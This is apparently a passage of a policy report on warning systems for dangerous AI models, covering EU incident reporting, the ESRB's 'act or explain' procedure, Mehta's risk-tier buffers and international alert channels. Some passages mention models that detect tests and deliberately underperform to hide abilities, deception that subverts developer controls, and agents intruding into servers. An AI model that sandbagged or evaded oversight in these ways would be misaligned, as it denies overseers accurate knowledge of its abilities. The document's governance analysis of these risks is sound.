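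Developers have reasons to report late, such as fear of fines and bad publicity. Keeping reports confidential eases the fear of publicity. The Commission's position is that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, but the firm doubts whether this will hold in practice. The Commission also expects companies to record relevant data before anything goes wrong, because evidence of what led to an incident is easily lost.

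None of this helps with incidents that the developer doesn't notice, which may have been the problem in the Australian Medicare case. The Code's requirement to search outside sources for incidents helps only when someone else has noticed them.

Thresholds based on a model's abilities can trigger a warning before harm occurs, but a developer may not notice that a model has crossed one if the model recognises the test and underperforms. A company can allow for this by acting when it cannot rule out a dangerous ability, as OpenAI did in August. However, developers may be able to rule out fewer dangerous abilities as models improve. If every new model crossed the threshold, the threshold would no longer help officials decide which model to examine first.

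Signs that a model is hiding its abilities could trigger a warning. SB 53 covers deception that subverts a developer's controls, except in tests designed to provoke it. Cheating in an ordinary programming test would fall outside that exception, but the developer would still judge whether it showed a higher catastrophic risk. The EU's Code addresses hidden abilities more directly by defining deception to include detecting a test and deliberately underperforming. A signatory must update its report on a model if new evidence materially undermines the validity of its tests, and must provide the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

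## Who should have to answer a warning, and should the answer be forced?

An early and accurate warning still fails if nobody who receives it has the job of responding. In the invented case of Marl, whose agent entered a Danish hotel chain's server, the reporting rules determined which offices heard about the intrusion, but not who at Marl had to stop the agent or which official had to act on the report.

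Experts tend to hold several parties responsible at once. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 international experts, who rated from 1 to 5 how responsible different parties were for addressing 24 risks. Median ratings were 4 or 5 for developers of general-purpose models on nearly every risk, and for governments, regulators and standards bodies on most. The survey defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a company could score highly because it can change the model, and a ministry because it can make rules. Both ratings are reasonable, but when two parties are both "highly responsible", each may wait for the other to act.

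### Inside the developer

Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to define four responsibilities for systemic risk, allocate them within the company, and describe the allocation in the published or internal framework that governs their safety work. The table applies these responsibilities to Marl.

| Responsibility | What the holder does | Who might hold it at Marl |
|---|---|---|
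| Oversight | Supervises how the company assesses and reduces risks | The risk committee of the board |
| Ownership | Manages the risks and the response to serious incidents | The head of product, whose team runs the agent |
| Support and monitoring | Helps the owner and checks the work | The chief risk officer, who runs no product |
| Assurance | Tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate | The head of internal audit or an outside auditor |

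The head of product is the owner because she can switch the agent off. If the chief risk officer owned the problem, the head of product could treat safety as someone else's department. The other three roles exist partly because she loses sales if she switches the agent off, which gives her a reason to delay.

Commitment 8 also requires the company to promote a healthy attitude to risk and to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. If the British institute warned Marl that its model could attack payment systems, for example, the owner would need access to the model's logs and enough computing power to repeat the test.

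The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) examines how developers should interpret Commitment 8. It concentrates on the four responsibilities because they most need clarification, and turns its legal analysis into a detailed checklist. It also compares the commitment with good practice in other safety-critical industries. The checklist is advice, and only the EU's courts can give a final interpretation of the Act.

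A developer could also follow the Code and still breach the Act. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), developers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but only official harmonised standards create a legal presumption that they comply. A chart of responsibilities would therefore not protect Marl if the head of product had ignored the institute's letter.

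Some companies' published safety policies do not identify who is responsible for each risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores these policies, gave the chipmaker NVIDIA 50% for assigning risk owners. NVIDIA's policy describes separate risk teams that can intervene in development schedules and product launches, but it does not specify which risks each person or team owns. The company scored zero on whether it has a way to account for new risks discovered after a model's release, when many outside warnings would arrive.

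### In the regulator

The Commission requires developers such as Marl to assign ownership within the company, but no EU rule requires the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, to name the official who handles a qualified alert.

The Code's four responsibilities are only partly assigned for alerts. The AI Office owns an alert, since it has two weeks to decide what to do with it, but it also provides support through the panel's secretariat. Nobody clearly oversees closed alerts, and nobody is assigned to check later whether the office was right to close them. The European Ombudsman can investigate complaints of poor administration, but someone would have to know that the alert existed to complain about it.

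The AI Office could fix part of this without new legislation by making one senior post, with a deputy, responsible for every alert. But companies would then know whom to lobby, and the holder might be blamed for a commissioner's decision. The office could reduce the first problem by publishing the post but not the handling of each case, and the second by requiring any superior who overrules the holder to sign the decision.

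### In a government with no AI regulator

Many governments have told public bodies to assess AI risks without creating a regulator that can act on the results. In the study of twenty jurisdictions, 46% of the provisions on assessing systemic risk assign the duty to a public authority rather than a company. The United Kingdom has ten of these, about a third of the total, followed by Australia with four and Brazil with three. Where legislators have gone further, as in the EU, South Korea, Kenya and Japan, the duty falls mainly on developers.

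A law can require someone to assess a risk without requiring anyone to respond to the assessment. Suppose the UK AI Security Institute finds that a model on general sale can steal money through a flaw in banking software. The Financial Conduct Authority can make banks strengthen their defences, and the Information Commissioner can act if personal data leaks, but neither has a general power to make the developer repair the model. Both could do their jobs properly while the model went on attacking another sector whose regulator had not heard of the model.

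As of December 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's Cabinet committee on AI gives Britain's most senior ministers responsibility for the subject. The committee can settle disputes between departments, but it is poorly suited to receiving urgent technical findings outside working hours. British emergency planning already gives each type of emergency a lead government department, which prepares for it and coordinates the response. Ministers could assign a lead department for findings about AI models without a statute. The department could not force a developer to make a repair, but it would have to ask for one, and Parliament would know which minister to question if it did not. Mehta's pre-assigned response groups, described in an earlier section, would be a more detailed version of the same idea.

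### What silence costs the recipient

Naming an owner for a warning does not make the owner respond. An official who is free to stay silent faces no consequences for ignoring experts unless a disaster happens, and perhaps not even then if nobody can prove that she read the warning. If she acts, the developer and its lawyers object immediately, and if the measure works, there is no disaster to show that it was needed.

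A duty to answer requires someone to understand a warning well enough to write down why it is wrong or why it can wait, and the experts can check what she writes. The reply also stays on record, so if the dismissed danger materialises a year later, an inquiry can see what the official knew and whether her reasons were sensible at the time. This protects careful officials as well as exposing careless ones.

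A duty to answer works only if someone reads the answers and judges whether they are good enough. Otherwise, the official can send the same stock reply to every warning. A body set up under EU financial law has reviewed answers this way for years.

### The European Systemic Risk Board

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) watches for dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole, such as a housing bubble in several countries at once. The EU founded it after the 2008 financial crisis, through *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010). The president of the European Central Bank chairs it, and the governors of the national central banks hold most of the votes. Like the AI panel, it can warn and advise but cannot give orders.

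Under the regulation, a warning identifies a risk, and the Board can adopt one by a simple majority of the voting members present. A recommendation also proposes a remedy with a timetable, and needs two-thirds of the votes cast. Only a recommendation creates a duty to answer, which lawyers call "act or explain". The recipient must tell the Board, the European Parliament, the Council of member states and the Commission what it has done, and must "substantiate any inaction".

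The procedure is set out in a handbook by the ESRB (2016). Recipients fill in a template by the deadline in the recommendation. A team from other member institutions then assesses the replies, with at least two people examining each one and nobody assessing their own country. They discuss gaps with the recipient before awarding a grade:

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Acted, fully compliant | 1 |
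| Acted, largely compliant | 0.75 |
| Acted, partially compliant | 0.5 |
| Acted, materially non-compliant | 0.25 |
| Acted, non-compliant | 0 |
| Did not act, but explained this sufficiently | 1 |
| Did not act, and did not explain this sufficiently | 0 |

A government that refuses for a good reason gets the same score as one that does everything the Board asked. Refusing without a good reason scores zero, the same as taking measures that achieve almost nothing.

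If the Board finds an explanation inadequate, it informs the recipient, the Parliament and the Council. When the recommendation is public, the Parliament can also invite the Board's chair to present the finding, and the recipient can ask to take part in the discussion. That is the most serious consequence available, and the handbook acknowledges that the Board has no enforcement powers and relies on peer pressure and publicity.

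### Did governments act or explain?

Governments have mostly either acted on the European Systemic Risk Board's recommendations or explained why they did not. In June 2019 the Board sent recommendations on risky housing markets to Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. Its *Compliance report* (2023) covers the third and last round of replies. Governments had acted on 13 of 18 items and had not acted on four, and the assessors accepted the explanation for two of those four. They could not assess the remaining item because it depended on a legal change that the country had not made. Finland, Luxembourg and Sweden were rated fully compliant, Belgium and the Netherlands largely compliant, and Denmark partially compliant. Most grades had improved since the previous round, so asking repeatedly may have helped.

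These grades measure responses, and the danger can remain even after a good response. Housing risks remained elevated in all six countries, and prices kept rising in most of them until 2022. For long-term reforms, such as changes to mortgage rules, the assessors checked only whether the measures went in the right direction.

Germany's case shows that assessors can accept an explanation in place of the action they recommended. In December 2021 the Board recommended that Germany limit the size of mortgages relative to the value of the home. Germany set no limit and instead publicly urged banks to be cautious. It reported, using data from a single credit broker, that the average new loan had fallen from 83% of the home's value in 2019 to 73% in late 2022. According to the ESRB's *Compliance report of Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2024), the assessors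 thought that a limit would have been prudent and that public appeals were unlikely to have the same effect. They still accepted the explanation. Germany had followed other advice, including by making banks hold more capital, and its overall grade was "fully compliant".

Act or explain still required the German authorities to collect figures, defend them to specialists and listen to criticism of their data, none of which a silent ministry has to do, though a critic could argue that it lets governments off lightly. There is also some sign that it influenced policy, since the ESRB noted that Austria and Germany had announced new housing measures after it issued its recommendations. They may have planned these anyway, and no study of the grades can show what they would have done without the Board.

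The procedure is slow. Germany received a warning in 2019 and a recommendation in 2021. Its reporting deadline was in mid-2023, and its grade was published in July 2024. The Board moved the reporting deadline for a different recommendation, made in 2019, from December 2023 to June 2025, according to an ESRB *Summary Compliance Report* (2026).

The Board's work on cyberattacks is closest to the problem of AI. In December 2021 it recommended a system for coordinating financial authorities' response to a major cyber incident, and wanted it working by January 2025. In June 2026, another ESRB *Summary Compliance report* (2026) graded the EU's three financial supervisory authorities "largely compliant" for analysing the obstacles to the system. That grade doesn't show that they are ready for an attack. The assessors found the analysis rather theoretical, because the authorities had little experience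 from exercises or real incidents.

### What would carry over to AI

An AI version would need deadlines of days or weeks, since a model can go on sale and become out of date before the first reply arrives under the Board's procedure. In the invented Tamarind case, the AI Office closed an alert about a model that could find flaws in railway signalling. Under act or explain, it would have had to write to the panel and the member states within, say, two weeks. It might have replied that the signalling companies had repaired the flaws. Two panel members who had not worked on the alert could then have checked this with the companies and marked the explanation as sufficient or insufficient.

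Peer pressure would be harder to reproduce. The Board's members are central bankers and supervisors who meet at least four times a year, and many run the institutions that receive its recommendations. A governor who sends a weak explanation has to face colleagues who know the subject. The AI Office would explain itself to part-time scientists whom the Commission selects and whose terms it can decline to renew. The AI panel would therefore depend more on publicity or on a third party, such as the European Parliament, to put pressure on the Office when it answers poorly.

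Deciding what to publish is also difficult. The Board decides case by case whether to publish a warning, after telling the Council, and the recipient then has the right to publish its own view. A description of an unrepaired flaw in railway signals should stay secret, but the fact that the panel had sent an alert, and the AI Office's deadline for answering, could usually be public. Even this might move the developer's share price, so there is a case for publishing nothing until the office has answered.

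The Board's record also gives some evidence on whether experts become more cautious when their words have consequences. In the housing cases it issued 18 warnings, eight in 2016 and five each in 2019 and 2021, but only eight recommendations, all to countries it had already warned. This could be because people use the stronger measure more sparingly, or more simply because recommendations are the next step after a warning and need more votes.

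### Political choices

Another objection to a duty to act is that it would let experts decide matters that belong to politicians. Scientists can estimate how likely Tamarind is to stop trains, but they have no special authority to decide whether that danger justifies taking the model away from the hospitals and small firms that depend on it. The public did not elect the panel's 60 members and cannot vote them out. If an alert automatically forced a withdrawal, 31 of them could make that choice for the whole EU, and the commissioner who answers to the Parliament could truthfully say she had no say in it.

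EU case law suggests the same conclusion. In the Meroni judgment of 1958, the Court of Justice held that the Commission's forerunner could delegate clearly defined executive powers but not wide discretion to choose between policy aims. In 2014 the court allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority to ban certain financial trades in emergencies, because the law closely defined the conditions and courts could review the decisions.

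Lawyers use the Meroni doctrine mainly in disputes about EU agencies, and no court has applied it to the scientific panel. As of December 2026 it has little bearing on the panel, since the AI Office decides what to do about every alert. A law that made the Commission withdraw a model whenever the panel had "reason to suspect" a risk would be much more exposed to a Meroni challenge, because it would give a broad judgement on a vague standard to a body whose acts a company might struggle to contest in court. A rule that suspended sales for 14 days after two laboratories had measured the same result would probably be safer, especially if the Commission could lift the suspension.

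A duty to answer largely avoids the problem. The official still weighs the trains against the hospitals, but she only has to state how she did it.

### Pressure on the experts

The more an alert can do, the more people will want to influence it. Developers now have limited reason to lobby panel members, because the AI Office may close the panel's alerts. If 31 votes could halt sales, a developer and its rivals would want to lobby every undecided member, and a government with a favoured national company might do the same.

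The ESRB's founding regulation bans its members from taking instructions, and separately bans member states, EU institutions and everyone else from trying to influence them. The AI Act contains only the first ban, and the panel's implementing regulation does not add the second. The central bank governors on the ESRB also have secure posts and staff to support them. A university researcher with a two-year term on the panel has less protection, and may hope for research grants from the people her warnings would offend.

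Lawmakers could copy the second ban and make terms longer and non-renewable, but neither change would remove the pressure. A duty to answer gives lobbyists less to gain, because a developer that blocks an alert only prevents the AI Office from having to write a letter.

### When a forced response discourages warnings

Experts may also keep quiet because they fear what their warning will set in motion. The following calculation is an illustration with invented costs. Suppose an unwarned disaster costs *L* and a false alarm costs *C*, and that a warning always prevents the disaster. If the probability of disaster is *p*, silence costs *pL* on average and a warning costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Warning is cheaper when

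*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose the harm from failing to warn about a real danger, *L*, is 100. If the harm from a false alarm is 1, perhaps because officials spend a few days checking it, experts should warn when the probability of danger exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. If a warning automatically takes the model off the market and the harm from a false alarm is 25, the threshold is 25/125, or 20%.

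Now take ten models, each with a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Under the first rule, the experts warn about all ten. On average they prevent one disaster, saving 100, and raise nine false alarms, costing 9. Under the second rule, the nine false alarms would cost 225, so the experts reasonably say nothing, and on average one disaster happens. The public loses out because officials never learn that experts saw a one-in-ten chance of disaster in each model, which they could have used.

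The threshold could rise further if experts consider harm to themselves. Everyone would know who had wrongly halted a popular product, but few would know who had stayed silent before a disaster. If a member felt the full harm of a false alarm but only half the harm of a disaster, she would warn only if the probability of disaster were above 25/75, or about 33%.

This calculation makes the voluntary system look better than it is, because it assumes that a warning always works. Officials who are free to ignore warnings will sometimes do so. If a warning prevents the disaster only with probability *q*, the threshold becomes *C* / (*C* + *qL*). The next table uses invented values for *q* as well, and shows the average gain from warning compared with staying silent.

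| What the warning requires | *C* | *q* | Warn above | Gain if *p* is 10% | Gain if *p* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 20% | 5% | 1.1 | 9.5 |
| An answer | 3 | 50% | 6% | 2.3 | 23.5 |
| A withdrawal | 25 | 90% | 22% | −13.5 | 32.5 |

With these numbers, a duty to answer raises the threshold by only about one percentage point and more than doubles the gain. A false alarm does little harm because it leads to a letter and some checking while the product stays on sale. Automatic withdrawal does best when the experts think a disaster is as likely as not, and is harmful when they merely suspect one. The two duties do equally well at a probability of about 35%. Different numbers would move that point, and nobody has measured *q* for any AI warning channel. If officials answered with stock phrases, *q* might be no higher than it is today and the extra work would be wasted.

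### Making a false alarm cheaper

A forced measure can be temporary. If a warning led to a two-week pause for new customers and a false alarm then cost 5, the threshold in the simple formula would fall from 20% to about 5%. A pause also gives the developer a reason to hand over evidence quickly, since evidence of safety ends it.

The European Commission's implementing regulation requires the secure system for alerts to let the panel withdraw, correct or modify an alert after sending it. An expert can therefore warn on early evidence and retract the warning if better tests contradict it. The regulation does not specify whether withdrawing an alert would also end a measure that the AI Office had already launched, and a binding system would have to settle this.

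Temporary measures tend to last, though. When the two weeks run out, the official must either let sales resume or extend the pause, and extending it is safer for her career. A pause renewed every two weeks for a year would cost about as much as a withdrawal, and experts who expected this would go back to keeping quiet about a 10% risk. It would help to limit the number of renewals and to require fresh evidence and a more senior official's approval for each one.

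## How should a warning move up from finding to action?

A senior official can approve, extend or end a forced measure only if the warning reaches her. In the invented case of Heron, a model that could break into the software that runs water pumps, the head of the water agency had no rule for when to involve the minister, and her note waited nine days. Researchers have proposed warning routes that a government could set up before an emergency. In September 2026, several governments began discussing how to pass warnings between countries.

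### Finders, a coordinator and defenders

In June 2024 Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed the design that Mehta later adapted. Their memo, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, defines three roles. Finders discover that a model has a dangerous ability. They may be the developer's staff, government testers, contractors or independent researchers. The coordinator, a government office, receives their reports, sorts them and passes them on. Defenders, mainly government agencies and developers, take practical steps to reduce the danger.

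In the memo's example, a company discovers during development that its model can break into simulated computer systems on its own. The company tells the coordinator, who forwards the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect U.S. critical infrastructure. CISA confirms that the model can find certain flaws in old systems. It then signs a contract with the developer and the infrastructure operators to search for such flaws regularly, so that the operators can repair them before attackers get a similar tool.

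Congress would choose a lead agency for each of six areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear weapons, deception and manipulation, and loss of control. The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) would handle threats outside these areas until a better-suited agency took over. Very severe and urgent threats, such as those that could kill hundreds of people, would go to the President and the National Security Council. Heron's country had no such rule.

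The coordinator would need about $8 million a year at first to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted to put it in the Bureau of Industry and Security, which was already receiving reports under President Biden's executive order. They warned that the next administration might cancel the order, which it did in January 2025. They also listed the AI Safety Institute as a possible host, since companies might be less wary of a body that is not a regulator.

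The plan would require the largest developers to report but would not restrict how they run their business. If a lead agency wanted a developer to withdraw a model, it would have to persuade the company or use a power from outside the plan, such as export controls.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea at greater length. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. The comparison has limits because a software flaw usually has one maker who can repair it, whereas defenders against a model that can hack may have to fix every system it could attack.

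Many of the experts interviewed for the paper thought that existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Under vague definitions, companies that fear liability may report everything and swamp the coordinator, while others may keep quiet because they doubt that the legal protection for reports covers theirs. The paper also identifies a lack of reliable tests, but it does not try to solve this and assumes that testing will improve.

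The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 followed a similar route, although nobody had planned it. Amazon's researchers acted as finders, the Commerce Department as coordinator, and the department and Anthropic as defenders. A plan could have settled in advance how officials should explain such a finding to the developer and what standard they would apply.

### Mehta's buffers

Mehta keeps the three roles and adds measurements that determine how strict a developer's controls must be. His approach is modeled on Basel III, the international rules that make banks with riskier assets hold more capital. A developer with a riskier model would have to test it more and accept tighter limits on its use, which he calls buffers. The system covers models that developers use internally, including those that EU law may not reach.

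Finders would report on the four subjects listed earlier, from dangerous capabilities to alignment failures. The coordinator would then rank each report by how much damage the model could do, whether a breach is confirmed or only possible, and whether similar signs have appeared at other companies. If one trick got past the safeguards of two companies' models in the same period, the coordinator would see a pattern where each company might see only an isolated fault.

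Each report would go to one of four response groups, which would cover cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each group would keep a plan ready, with immediate steps such as cutting a model off from the network. Members would come from government, universities and civil society, along with some rotating company staff, who would have to step aside from cases involving their employer.

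Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the computing power used in training. *A* is the model's autonomy, from 0 to 1, compared with the most autonomous system in the industry. *R* is its reach, also from 0 to 1, compared with the most widely deployed model.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how thoroughly experts have tried to make the model misbehave. It discounts hours worked by testers who depend on the developer or have limited access:

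CRTH = sum over all testing teams of (hours × independence × access)

The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under hostile prompts and during long tasks. Mehta describes what goes into it but gives no formula.

He applies these measures to an invented research agent, Model X, which about 400 researchers use inside one company. It took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Its autonomy score is 0.70, with a plausible range from 0.55 to 0.85, and its reach is 0.15, with a range from 0.10 to 0.25. Its reach is above the minimum because it can write code that feeds into the company's products. The central estimate is

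3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25.

Mehta bases the buffer on the top of both ranges:

3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10^25.

The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10^25, so Model X falls into it only because of the uncertainty. He wants secrecy to move companies' models into stricter tiers in this way, and stresses that this company had disclosed only some of the tools its agent could use.

But the company's silence about tools is not what puts the model in the strictest tier. Even if the company had proved that autonomy was exactly 0.70, the upper estimate would still be 5.25 × 10^25, which is within that tier. If it had instead proved that reach was exactly 0.15, the estimate would fall to about 3.8 × 10^25, below that tier. The company would therefore benefit more from disclosing where the agent's work ends up than from disclosing its tools.

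The testing record looks like this:

| Testing team | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own testers | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. The national institute could make up the difference with 1,030 more hours at its present level of access, or with 412 if the company gave it access to the model's internals, which the company would have good reason to do.

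Model X also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the minimum of 0.75. The company would have to limit what the agent can write to, suspend its access to product code until an independent audit, stop giving it new users or tools, and let outsiders evaluate it again.

Mehta labels the access weights and every threshold as illustrative, and he does not derive the independence weights from data. A pilot would have to find values that separate dangerous models from safe ones.

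The scale has a problem that better numbers would not fix. It compares a model's autonomy with that of the industry's leader, so a rival could halve Model X's score by releasing an agent twice as autonomous. The upper estimate would then fall to about 3.2 × 10^25 and the controls could loosen, although Model X would be as dangerous as before. In a fast-moving field, the rules on last year's most dangerous models could loosen in this way, though Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the industry.

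The same problem affects his plan to tighten requirements for everyone when the whole industry is advancing quickly. His main signal is growth in the leading companies' combined ECAR. If every company's agents became twice as autonomous at once, their relative scores would not change, so this signal would not show the jump. Detecting it would depend on his two other signals, which are dangerous-capability test results that cross a declared threshold and the rate of improvement on standard tasks.

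Mehta lists seven ways in which the system could fail:

| Failure | Some of his remedies |
|---|---|
| Companies gain influence over the regulator | Waiting periods before officials can join a developer; disclosure of private meetings |
| The government abuses the coordinator's power, for example to demand secret access to models | Legal limits on how it uses reports; expiry unless the legislature renews the system |
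| Only large companies can afford to comply | Lighter duties for less capable models |
| Developers move to countries with weaker rules | Shared minimum standards; export controls |
| Strict rules slow useful research or push it underground | Coverage of only the most advanced projects and main computing providers |
| Companies race to pass a milestone before the rules tighten, or hide their progress | Gradual tightening; audits; penalties for false reports |
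| Companies improve their scores without reducing the risk | Standard scoring tables; outside audits |

He sees the second failure as a limitation of any system with a central coordinator, because a hostile government could inherit a reporting system that companies joined voluntarily.

Mehta reports no experiments testing the system, and he acknowledges a possible objection that his metrics are "estimates layered on estimates" and could give false assurance. He also points out that a central bank can lend money to stop a banking panic, but that nobody has an equivalent remedy for a misaligned model that is already spreading.

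### Preparing without a forecast

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments rely too much on predicting particular threats. Its main example is the British risk register, which ranked an influenza pandemic as the top risk from 2008 to 2020. Planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the disease, as happened with COVID-19.

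They recommend that governments prepare capabilities that would help in many kinds of emergencies. In their paper, a capability is something a government can do, such as containing a model already in use, rather than something a model can do. Their method has three steps.

The planners first collect scenarios, choosing them for variety rather than likelihood. The scenarios cover loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. The cyberattack scenarios vary by whether someone intended the harm, whether few or many people have the technology, and whether a human approves the decisive action.

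They then rate each government capability against each scenario, judging whether it would meet a need, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. If a capability would meet a need, they also rate its effectiveness and side effects on a three-point scale.

Finally, the government chooses a rule for setting priorities. A cautious government might favour measures that help in the most scenarios without serious side effects, while another might prepare only for the worst cases.

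A full study would rate 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios. The researchers have rated 13 of the scenarios, each no more than twice, and they did the rating themselves. Under most ranking rules, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest. The order changed when they counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis, with mobilising institutions qualifying in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32%. A government that could only mobilise institutions would therefore help a little in many crises but rarely stop one.

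All but one of the 13 capabilities generally required preparation. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 were indispensable, so a government lacking any one of them would fail. The paper describes these rankings as tentative, which is appropriate given how few ratings they are based on.

The three designs require different kinds of foresight. The Federation's requires testers who can recognise a dangerous ability before anyone uses it. If a model hides the ability, the chain has no finding to pass on. Mehta's doesn't require knowing which disaster is coming, but it does require measurable quantities that rise with the danger. The design by Mengesha and colleagues requires neither, but its scenarios must be varied. In the 2000s, 12 of American planners' 15 national scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed their list of capabilities towards it.

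Capability-based planning does not tell officials when to act, as the researchers acknowledge. It could complement the other two designs, because a response group needs both a signal and the means to respond to it. The researchers also recommend choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, much as Kraprayoon and colleagues did two years earlier. This is probably a sensible place to start, since the two teams began with different assumptions and reached the same advice.

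### Escalation between states

An agent run by a company in one country can break into a computer in another, as an OpenAI agent did in Australia. As of December 2026, none of the three main proposals for handling such cases has produced a working body with powers over developers.

| Proposal | Status | Membership | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| International institution in the Finnish-Norwegian call | An idea for UN member states to explore | None; 22 leaders signed the call at its launch | None |
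| Canada's Technology Stability Board | Under discussion on 3 December | None announced | None |
| US-China incident channel | Agreed in September, still in development in mid-November | United States and China | To notify the other government |

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their call on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. It also asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. The 22 signatories, who included both Finland's president and its prime minister, represented 20 countries and the European Commission.

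The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the call at its launch. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear programmes. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), drawing on a Politico interview with Stubb, reports that he also prefers a body like the IAEA within the UN but has left its form open to avoid putting off governments that distrust the UN.

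The comparison makes the proposal sound stronger than it is. IAEA inspectors can visit nuclear sites because governments have signed agreements to admit them. The call contains no such agreement, and the two countries whose companies build the most capable models have not joined it. The day after the launch, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

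Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a global "technology stability" body in mid-September, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). He wanted it to resemble the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with G7 counterparts and said the board would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. This would go further than the financial board, which does not examine individual banks. To test unreleased models, the new board would need the companies' consent or laws in the countries where the companies operate.

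On 3 December Solomon called the need for a global safety board urgent but did not say whether it would definitely be set up, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Uuk reports that the civil society groups that want the EU to use its full powers have also asked it to back the board.

The US-China channel has gone furthest because both governments have agreed to it. They announced it after Trump's September meeting with Xi Jinping, along with a dialogue whose next exchange was due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents but do not specify what counts as an incident, who operates the channel or how soon either side must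 use it.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China were still creating the channel. Each country would use it to quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also described the channel as in development.

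Even a fully built warning channel might receive little information. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian article, points out that no US federal law requires developers to report safety incidents to the government. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical expertise. Many of China's best experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's models.

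Suppose an American company's AI agent enters a Chinese port's computers and the company tells nobody. Washington has no warning to send, and Beijing may discover the agent and mistake it for an American attack. Beijing could still use the channel to ask Washington about the intrusion before retaliating, but a government that had ordered such an attack would be unlikely to report it.

### Where the chain breaks

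The finder-coordinator-defender design depends on secrecy because defenders need time before attackers learn of the danger. But secrecy also hides delay, because if only the coordinator and one agency know about a report, nobody else can ask why they haven't acted. Many security researchers partly solve this by publishing a software flaw after a fixed period, often 90 days, even if the maker has not repaired it. Similarly, a coordinator could be required to tell a legislative committee about every report still open after a set time, without publishing the technical details.

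A government may buy or fund the technology it is warned about. In the Federation's example, CISA learns that a model is dangerous and becomes its customer. This may be the best use of the model, since the operators get their systems repaired. But if a later test showed that the model sometimes ignored instructions, CISA could recommend withdrawal only by giving up a tool it relied on. Mehta requires his response groups to be independent of the developers that report to them, but he does not discuss agencies that buy a developer's model. An agency that is a customer should probably have to declare the contract and leave the decision to someone else.

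Funding can create a milder conflict. Canada is investing $150 million in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI while promoting a board that would evaluate AI models. If the board ever examined a model from his organisation, Canada would be judging its own investment.

If an intelligence agency classified the Heron finding, the head of the water agency might not be allowed to read it, and the engineers at the waterworks almost certainly would not be. Getting a security clearance can take months. The intelligence agency could write a second version that left out the evidence and told the engineers only which pumps to disconnect. Governments can also do some of the work beforehand. Mengesha and colleagues point out that allies can exchange scenario libraries without classification problems, because the scenarios come from published sources.

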